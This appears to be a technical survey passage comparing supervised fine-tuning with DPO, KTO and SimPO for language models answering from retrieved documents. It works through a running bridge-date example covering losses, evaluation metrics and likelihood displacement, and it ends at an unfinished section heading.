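# Supervised fine-tuning on single reference answers versus preference optimisation for language models that answer from evidence

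## Answering from retrieved documents, and what a model can be trained on

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. RAG suits knowledge that was never in the model's training text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples. The answer should be evidence-grounded, meaning that it rests on the supplied documents and not on what the model learned in training.

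Models often fall short of that, so developers train them further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate one good answer per question, the reference answer. Preference optimisation trains it on judgements that some answers are better than others. Researchers disagree about how much the judgements add, and most of the direct comparisons use small open models from 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

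### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. One neural network turned every chunk into a vector (a list of numbers), and another did the same for the question. The system fetched the chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. A generator of 400 million parameters then processed the question together with each fetched chunk, and the system combined the resulting probabilities into one answer. An operator could update the system's knowledge by swapping the document index, without retraining.

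*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same three steps of indexing, retrieval and generation in later systems, which paste the chunks into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Many systems now add keyword search and a reranker, a second model that reorders the results. In the "agentic" systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides when to search and what to search for. The training experiments in *Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) use a simpler setup with one prompt and one answer. Their prompts mix the relevant chunk with up to 25 irrelevant ones, in random order.

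Suppose a user asks when a harbour bridge opened, and the search returns ten chunks. One gives the correct date, 1932. Another, from an article about a railway bridge upriver, gives 1923. The other eight are about subjects such as ferries and tolls. This mix of relevant text with irrelevant or misleading text is called a noisy context. The model can still answer incorrectly even though the right date is in the prompt.

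### How a model fails with the right chunk present

The position of the 1932 chunk in the context may affect whether the model answers correctly. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle of the context. They ran a similar test on newer models, with 20 documents per question and the relevant one at five different positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.5 points for the 8-billion version and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Accuracy varied even less with position for models that reason at length before answering.

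A chunk's position in the prompt therefore now matters mainly for small models, and perhaps not much even for them. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that with real search results, carefully ordering the chunks did no better than shuffling them. Their explanation is that the relevant chunk and the most misleading ones both tend to rank near the top, so a favourable position helps both.

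Misleading chunks are the more serious trouble. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

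Adding a passage with a distraction score above 0.8 next to the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages scoring below 0.2 lowered it by about 5 points at most. Cuconasu and colleagues found at least one strong distractor among the top ten results for over 60% of questions.

In an example from Amiraz and colleagues that is close to the bridge case, the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born and the passage gives his son's birth date. Model-written passages of this type were among the least distracting they tested. The most distracting were usually real search results that a retriever and a reranker had both mistakenly ranked highly. The 1923 chunk is therefore probably a harder test if a good search engine ranks it second than if a researcher invents it.

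Newer models seem to lose less accuracy. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked questions about long documents and added four others on the same topic that lacked the answer. With these added, gpt-5-mini got 70.7% right, compared with 74.8% with four random documents of similar length and 76.3% with the source document alone. For the two other models they tested, accuracy was not always lower with on-topic documents than with random ones. The questions and document lengths differ too much from those of Amiraz and colleagues to compare the size of the losses directly.

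A model's memory can also override the supplied text. If its training text often gave 1930 for the harbour bridge, the model may answer 1930 even with the 1932 chunk in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the established name for this, context-memory conflict, and reserves inter-context conflict for supplied documents that contradict each other. The two bridge chunks only seem to contradict each other if the reader misses that there are two bridges. How often memory overrides the document depends heavily on the test. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares an older study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with another in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. He attributes most of the gap to the documents, which were crudely edited in the first study and fluent in the second.

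### Two kinds of training data

An SFT example for the bridge question consists of the question, the ten chunks and one target, such as "The bridge opened in 1932." Training raises the probability of that sentence given that input. The input includes the 1923 chunk, but the target doesn't mark 1923 as a mistake.

Preference data keep the same input and add more answers. Several models, or one model sampled several times, might produce "The bridge opened in 1932", "The bridge opened in 1923" and "No answer". A person or a program then judges them. A preference pair is two answers to the same input, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the 1932 answer might be chosen and the 1923 answer rejected. Some methods need only a good-or-bad label on each answer. Each such label or pair is one feedback instance, and a single question can yield many. This complicates comparisons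 with supervised fine-tuning, because a preference-trained model has usually been trained on more answers per question as well as some bad ones, and either could explain a difference in results.

People can write the reference answers. Lewis and colleagues trained on answers from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions for which annotators wrote full-sentence answers from retrieved passages. Writing answers this way is slow. People who rank answers don't have to write them, but they still have to read the passages, because they can't choose between 1932 and 1923 without checking which bridge each chunk describes.

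A stronger model can write the reference answers. Song and colleagues tried using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that received only the relevant chunks, and also tried using the best of eight models' answers to the full, noisy input. An answer written from only the relevant chunks is more likely to be right, but writing it is an easier task than the one the trained model will have to do.

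The model being trained can also supply answers, which researchers call on-policy. These contain that model's own mistakes, which matters if rejected answers are meant to discourage those mistakes. Song and colleagues used mostly off-policy answers. Their pool of models included the two small Llama models that they later trained, but the 8-billion-parameter one wrote only 9.6% of the chosen answers and 17.5% of the rejected ones.

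Machine labels are cheap. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 short calls to five current models, or roughly a cent each. At that rate, one verdict on each of the 192,000 answers that Song and colleagues collected would cost about $2,000. Generating the answers costs more per call because every prompt includes the retrieved chunks. The average prompt ran from about 750 to 3,900 words, depending on the source of the question. SFT does not necessarily avoid this expense. Picking the best of eight answers as the reference requires generating and scoring all eight, and preference pairs can then be made from them at almost no extra cost.

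### Measuring an answer

Sorting answers for training and grading the trained model both need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues use four common measures that each compare the model's answer with a known true answer.

- Inclusion, which papers often call accuracy, checks whether the text of the true answer occurs inside the model's answer.
- A language-model judge receives the question and both answers, and returns a verdict on whether the core content of the true answer is there.
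- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the model's answer gives precision $P$, dividing by the length of the true answer gives recall $R$, and the score is $2PR/(P+R)$.
- BERTScore computes a similar score but matches words by the similarity of their vectors in context, so that synonyms count.

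If the true answer is "The bridge opened in 1932", and the judge refuses to credit hedges, five possible answers score as follows.

| Model's answer | Inclusion | Judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1932. | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The bridge opened in 1932, or possibly in 1923. | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| The bridge opened in 1923. | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No answer. | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

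ROUGE-L scores the answer with the wrong date far higher than the bare correct date, because four of the wrong answer's five words match the reference. Inclusion passes the hedged answer and fails the bare date. Wording mismatches like this probably explain why inclusion scores can be so much lower than judge scores. With only the relevant chunks in its prompt, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.439 on inclusion and 0.918 with the judge.

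BERTScore has a different weakness, as an example from Song and colleagues shows. The question was how many people died at the Chelmno extermination camp, and the relevant chunk gave 150,000 to 300,000. Four models' answers received BERTScores between 0.829 and 0.854, although only one was fully correct. The lowest-scoring answer gave the correct range and then added a wrong one from another chunk. It passed on the inclusion measure but was marked wrong by the judge. A gap of 0.02 in BERTScore can separate a right answer from a wrong one, while the same gap in ROUGE-L may mean very little, and averaging all four measures obscures this difference.

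The judge is the best of the four measures for free-form answers, and Luo and colleagues make it their main one because word overlap understates correctness, especially for wordy models. But the judge is also a model that can make mistakes, and its verdicts depend on its instructions. Luo and colleagues' judge marks every refusal as incorrect. That is fair when the source document always contains the answer, but it would penalise proper abstention, which is declining to answer because the documents do not contain the answer.

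These quirks also affect how training answers are sorted. The simpler of the two rules that Song and colleagues use adds an answer's inclusion score to its judge verdict. An answer that totals at least 1 can be "chosen" over any answer with a lower total. The five answers in the table then yield eight pairs. The full correct sentence beats the other four, while the bare date and the hedge each beat "1923" and "No answer". No pair sets "No answer" against "1923", since both total zero, so these data don't train a model to abstain rather than guess. Song and colleagues also grade their trained models with the measures that selected the training answers, which may overrate answers that happen to suit those measures.

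None of the four measures uses the documents. Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied documents support an answer's statements, and checking it requires a person or a model to compare the statements with the chunks. An answer can be faithful but wrong if the chunk contains a misprint. It can also be correct and appear faithful even though the model never used the chunk. Tang and colleagues note that a citation may only supply a source for something the model had already learned. They would credit the document only if the model could not answer correctly without it and supplying it changed the answer. An experimenter can probe this by removing the 1932 chunk, or altering its date, and seeing whether the answer changes.

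### The two positions

Song and colleagues favour preference optimisation because a model can learn things from comparisons that it cannot learn from a single reference answer. For example, a pair that ranks 1932 above 1923 marks 1923 as a tempting answer to avoid, while imitating a reference answer leaves this implicit.

The opposing position is that a model can learn most of what it needs from good reference answers. If the training prompts contain chunks like the 1923 one and the target answer is always right, the model already learns to ignore those chunks by imitation, and comparisons add a refinement at most. Amiraz and colleagues report training close to this, using correct answers with deliberately distracting passages in the prompt, though they do not argue against preference optimisation.

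## How SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO change a model

All four methods train a model by lowering a loss, a number that is smaller when the model fits the training data better. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. So whether training makes the wrong bridge date less likely depends on which answers the loss includes and what it compares them with.

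In the formulas, the prompt $x$ is the question with its chunks, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$. Models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product is tiny for any exact wording, so the losses use its natural logarithm. For example, a ten-token answer with a log-probability of -11 has a probability of about 1 in 60,000. This averages -1.1 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about one third.

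Suppose the model starts with a log-probability of -12 for "The bridge opened in 1932" and -10 for "The bridge opened in 1923", so it favours the wrong date. After some training, both are at -11. The 1932 sentence is the reference answer for SFT and the chosen answer for the other methods, and the 1923 sentence is the rejected answer.

### SFT: raise the reference answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the standard SFT loss. For one example with reference answer $y^*$ it is

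$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the example the loss falls from 12 to 11, or from 1.2 to 1.1 if the software averages over tokens. The log-probability of the 1923 sentence does not appear in the formula.

SFT still affects the wrong date, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the target token's probability lowers the others. Suppose each year is a single token, and after "The bridge opened in" the model gives 1923 a probability of 0.6, 1932 a probability of 0.3 and everything else 0.1. An SFT step on the correct date, 1932, raises its score in proportion to 0.7, the gap between its probability and one. The step lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to that token's probability,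 which is 0.6 for 1923.

But the same step also raises the probability of "The bridge opened in", which both sentences share, so the 1923 sentence as a whole can become more likely too. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this in Llama-2-70B-chat, a larger and older model than most in this debate. When they trained it with SFT on its own correct solutions to school maths problems, the log-probability of its incorrect solutions also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

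### DPO: widen the gap

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers train a separate model to give each answer a reward $r(x,y)$, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Pursuing reward alone can damage the model's writing, so the objective also penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{start}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training:

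$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{start}})$ over those answers. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed and positive otherwise. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model.

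This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

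$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcomes of pairwise contests. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ (the chosen answer) to $y_l$ (the rejected one) at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With the model in training put in place of the ideal one, the difference becomes the DPO margin $m$, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the judge's actual choice:

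$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

No separate reward model remains. In the bridge example, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 1 since the start and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (1 - (-1)) = 0.2$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.2)$, about 0.60, compared with 0.69 at the start, when the margin is always zero. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance that a judge prefers the 1932 answer. To reach 90%, the two changes would have to differ by about 22 at this $\beta$, but only by about 4.4 at a $\beta$ of 0.5. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from where it began.

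The gradient gives the direction of a training step:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of this push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.45 at a margin of 0.2, and under 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already separates well have little effect. Pairs that it ranks in the wrong order have the most effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model's text could degenerate.

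When two answers begin with the same words, the DPO gradient terms for those words cancel exactly. A DPO step on the bridge pair therefore trains the model on the years and whatever follows them, while SFT also trains it to write "The bridge opened in".

DPO also compares how much each answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model, not the log-probabilities themselves. The margin in the example is positive although the two dates are now equally likely. It would still be positive at -11.5 for the 1932 sentence and -10.5 for the 1923 one, when the 1923 sentence would be more likely. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that, after DPO training on chat data, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the DPO margin put in the right order.

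### KTO: judge each answer alone

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO an answer's gain is the change in its log-probability since the start, $r_\theta(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x))$, and the reference point is $z_0$. The loss for one answer is

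$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers. With both weights at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at zero, the 1932 answer contributes $1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 1)$, or 0.475. The 1923 answer contributes $1 - \sigma(0.1 \times (0-(-1)))$, also 0.475. Each began at 0.5.

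The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted in general, and in theory it is the KL divergence from the starting model. If $z_0$ were 2, the same gain of 1 for the 1932 answer would fall below the reference point, and its term would be 0.525. The model therefore cannot do well just by making all kinds of answers more likely. Computing the divergence exactly would require many sampled answers, so KTO estimates it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different one, such as the bridge question with an answer about ferry fares. It uses the average gain of these mismatched answers as $z_0$, or zero if the average is negative. If SFT on the same good answers came first, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting $z_0$ to zero, which avoids the computation.

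A KTO training step treats $z_0$ as a constant. It raises the probability of a good answer or lowers that of a bad one with a strength proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the gain equals the reference point and falls towards zero on either side. For a good answer with $u = -5$, it is under 0.01, so KTO practically ignores the answer, whereas DPO's factor at a margin of -5 is 0.99, almost the maximum. Ignoring the answer helps if its label is wrong, for example because a language-model judge passed the 1923 answer by mistake. As Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, it hurts if the label is right and the example is just difficult.

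Labelling each answer only as good or bad also loses some of the ranking. If a developer labels the hedge "1932, or possibly in 1923" good because it contains the right date, KTO raises its probability along with that of the full correct sentence. A preference pair can rank the correct sentence above the hedge.

### SimPO: compare averages per token

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses pairs but drops the starting model. Meng and colleagues wanted the quantity in training to match the one that guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability per token. Their loss is

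$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. With ten tokens each and $\beta = 2$, both bridge answers score $2 \times (-11/10) = -2.2$. The difference is zero, so with $\gamma = 1$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(-1)$, about 1.31. It was 1.62 at the start, when the wrong date was more likely. The $\beta$ here is much larger than DPO's because it multiplies an average per token instead of a change in a whole answer's log-probability.

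The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, s\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $s$ is $\sigma$ of the target margin minus the current difference in scores. In the example $s$ is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, because SimPO gives no credit for the distance the model has already come. Meeting the target would require a total gap of 5 in log-probability, which makes the 1932 sentence about 150 times as likely as the 1923 one.

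In DPO, a long answer changes the model more than a short one because it has more tokens. SimPO corrects for this by dividing an answer's log-probability by its length, which matters when answers range from a bare date to a paragraph. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their Mistral models wrote long, repetitive text.

Nothing in SimPO's loss penalises drift from the starting model. In the experiments, a small learning rate (the size of each training step) and varied training data kept SimPO models fairly close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues warn that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

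### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose training had gone differently, and the 1932 sentence had dropped from -12 to -13 while the 1923 sentence dropped from -10 to -14. The DPO margin is now $0.1 \times (-1 - (-4)) = 0.3$, better than the earlier 0.2. The other preference losses agree, with the same settings as before:

| | Start | Chosen rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the 1932 answer | -12 | -11 | -13 |
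| Log-probability of the 1923 answer | -10 | -11 | -14 |
| SFT loss | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| KTO loss, both answers added | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SimPO loss | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.17 |

Only SFT favours the outcome in which the correct answer gained probability. In the last column, the 1932 sentence is about a third as likely as it was at the start. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss functions do not determine which ones.

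Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For the bridge question, a shift to "It opened in 1932" would be benign, but a shift to 1930, the date from the model's memory, would not be.

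They showed both kinds in a deliberately minimal test. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered with a single token whether they agreed with a statement. Each model went through SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one prompt with one preference pair. In every setting, the probability of the preferred token fell, by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, which was mostly harmless because variants such as "yes" became more likely. When it was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

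They explain this geometrically. A model has a vector for each token and scores a possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the model's current internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are alike, most of what they share cancels, and the difference may point mainly away from the rejected token instead of towards the chosen one. Tokens whose vectors lie in that direction gain the most. For example, "Sure" and "Yes" both express agreement, so subtracting one vector from the other can leave a direction that has little to do with agreeing.

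For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer to get $S_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $S_l$. Their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. They took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range in UltraFeedback, a common set of chat preferences, and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers lost. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers gained. Counting the edits that turn one answer into the other predicted almost nothing.

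The bridge pair is probably risky, because its two sentences are identical up to the year and the two sums should be nearly equal. Meng and colleagues raise the same concern about maths, where changing one token turns "2+2=4" into "2+2=5".

Other researchers have also found the effect in ordinary training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out test data and found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 chosen summaries during DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that a significant share had become much less likely after one pass through the data.

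Researchers disagree about why DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that this fall is inevitable. Averaged over answers that the starting model would produce, the change in log-probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. But the chosen answers are only a selection of those answers, so their average can still rise. Razin and colleagues found that chosen answers did become more probable in low-similarity pairs, which counts against the claim that the fall is inevitable.

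Another explanation is that some rejected answers were already unlikely. Lowering their probability further can shift probability from nearly all answers to the one the model already favoured most, which researchers call the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as the same phenomenon as displacement and attributes it to lowering the probability of rejected answers. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), on-policy rejected answers reduce the squeezing because the model already gives them a fair amount of probability. This is a reason for some caution about data like those of Song and colleagues, in which other models wrote most of the rejected answers.

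An answer that appears in several pairs can also become less likely because the model overestimates how often it wins. Pan and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that a DPO step raises an answer's log-probability only if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the model currently implies. The hedge from the bridge example beats two answers and loses to one, so it wins two thirds of its pairs. If the model implies a higher rate, DPO correctly lowers the hedge's log-probability, so a fall in log-probability is not always a fault.

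These explanations are compatible, and the similarity account has the most direct experimental support. It covers DPO and, with adjustments, SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that a larger $\gamma$ in SimPO lowered the likelihood of chosen answers. Razin and colleagues do not settle whether the account applies to KTO. The table shows that KTO's loss can still allow good answers to become less likely, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate makes both good and bad answers less likely.

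Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, since DPO has improved many chat models. But they found serious damage when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the two answers were very similar. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on abstention data could cause the same problem if both answers in a pair decline to answer and differ only in wording.

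### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy is to put the chosen answer's own log-probability back into the loss. Pang and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over tokens, with weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the bridge example's combined loss is 1.70 when the chosen answer becomes more likely and 1.85 when both answers become less likely, so the order in the table reverses. Any weight above about 0.22 reverses it in this case.

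The SFT term also keeps raising the chosen answer's probability, however unlikely the rejected answer becomes. With plain DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer vanishes as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, as *3D-Properties* (2024) shows by analysing the gradients.

Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat generate 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 maths problems, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, making up to 10 pairs per problem. Plain DPO on these pairs reached 61.8% on the test problems, while DPO with the SFT term reached 73.1%. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO and rose with the added term. Running SFT before plain DPO did not help (60.3%), so the SFT signal apparently has to be present during preference training.

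Results from smaller models mostly agree. Meng and colleagues measured maths accuracy after training on chat preferences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO, but only to 67.4% after CPO, a related method whose loss includes an SFT term. CPO also kept more maths accuracy than DPO in two of the other three settings. However, CPO's loss, like SimPO's, does not compare the model with its starting version, so the SFT term may not account for the whole difference between CPO and DPO.

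The best weight for the SFT term seems to depend on the task. For maths, Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. For chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best results at 0.03. Its formula doesn't divide the SFT loss by answer length, which would make the two weights hard to compare. But the loss was probably averaged per token in practice. At the start of training, with a weight of 0.5, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss, which always starts at 0.69. That implies an SFT loss of about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a whole chat answer. So the chat weight was probably about a thirtieth of the maths weight, which would be too weak to reverse the order in the bridge example. Questions with one correct date resemble maths more than open-ended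 chat, which suggests a larger weight for them, although neither experiment used retrieved documents.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) adopted this remedy, using Pang and colleagues' loss because it reduced flattery and excessive agreement more than plain DPO did. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the collapse, but Razin and colleagues obtained higher refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few outliers account for much of the drop, so it instead adjusts the loss through low-probability tokens.

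Adding an SFT term to a preference loss also blurs the contrast between imitation and comparison. A developer who trains with Pang and colleagues' loss is doing both, so a gain over plain SFT comes from adding comparisons to the same imitation. The two can be similar even without the SFT term. Pan and colleagues prove that one online form of DPO approximately reduces to SFT on the chosen answers.

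### What each method needs

According to *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the DPO loss has one setting to tune, the KTO loss has three and the SimPO loss has two. The learning rates below come from Meng and colleagues or Ethayarajh and colleagues, who used or recommended them for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Feedback per question | Needs the starting model | Settings in the loss | Learning rate |
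|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One reference answer | No | None | 0.00002 |
| DPO | At least one pair | Yes | $\beta$ | 0.0000005 |
| KTO | At least one labelled answer | Yes | $\beta$, $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ | 0.000005 |
| SimPO | At least one pair | No | $\beta$, $\gamma$ | 0.0000003 to 0.000001 |

The feedback column matters most when questions are hard. If every sampled answer to the bridge question says 1923, a developer can't form a pair for DPO or SimPO unless someone supplies a correct answer. KTO can still use the bad answers. When bad answers outnumber good ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_D$ so that the total weight on good answers is 1 to 1.5 times the total on bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, this gives a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15.

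Dropping the starting model brings modest savings. In Meng and colleagues' test on eight H100 processors, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. A developer can also save that memory with DPO by computing the starting model's log-probabilities (-12 and -10 in the example) once and storing them, since that model never changes. KTO needs extra computation because it runs the model on mismatched questions and answers to estimate $z_0$.

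Tuning is the larger burden. The best $\gamma$ for SimPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four models that Meng and colleagues trained, and Xiao and colleagues found that SimPO's chat scores were sensitive to $\gamma$. Learning rates do not carry over between methods either, and Ethayarajh and colleagues put the best rate for KTO at 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. The highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried for any preference method was 0.000001, a fifth of the recommended rate for KTO, so their comparison may understate KTO's performance.

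Preference training also usually needs SFT beforehand. Without it, Ethayarajh and colleagues' DPO models rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO did not need SFT on Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters. Developers who start from a released "instruct" model rely on its maker's fine-tuning. Most experiments that compare DPO with SFT therefore test whether preference comparisons add anything to a model that has already had SFT.

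## The case for comparisons: two experiments in which DPO beat a single best answer

Two experiments provide much of the direct evidence that comparisons help models that work from supplied documents. In both, the researchers collected outputs from many models for each input, then trained one copy of a small Llama model with SFT on the best output and another with DPO on pairs of outputs. The DPO copy scored higher in both experiments. In Ext2Gen, by Song, Choi and Kim, the models answer questions from noisy contexts. An earlier paper by Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, did much the same for summaries. Hwanjun Song is the first author of both papers and the designs are very similar, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

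### The argument

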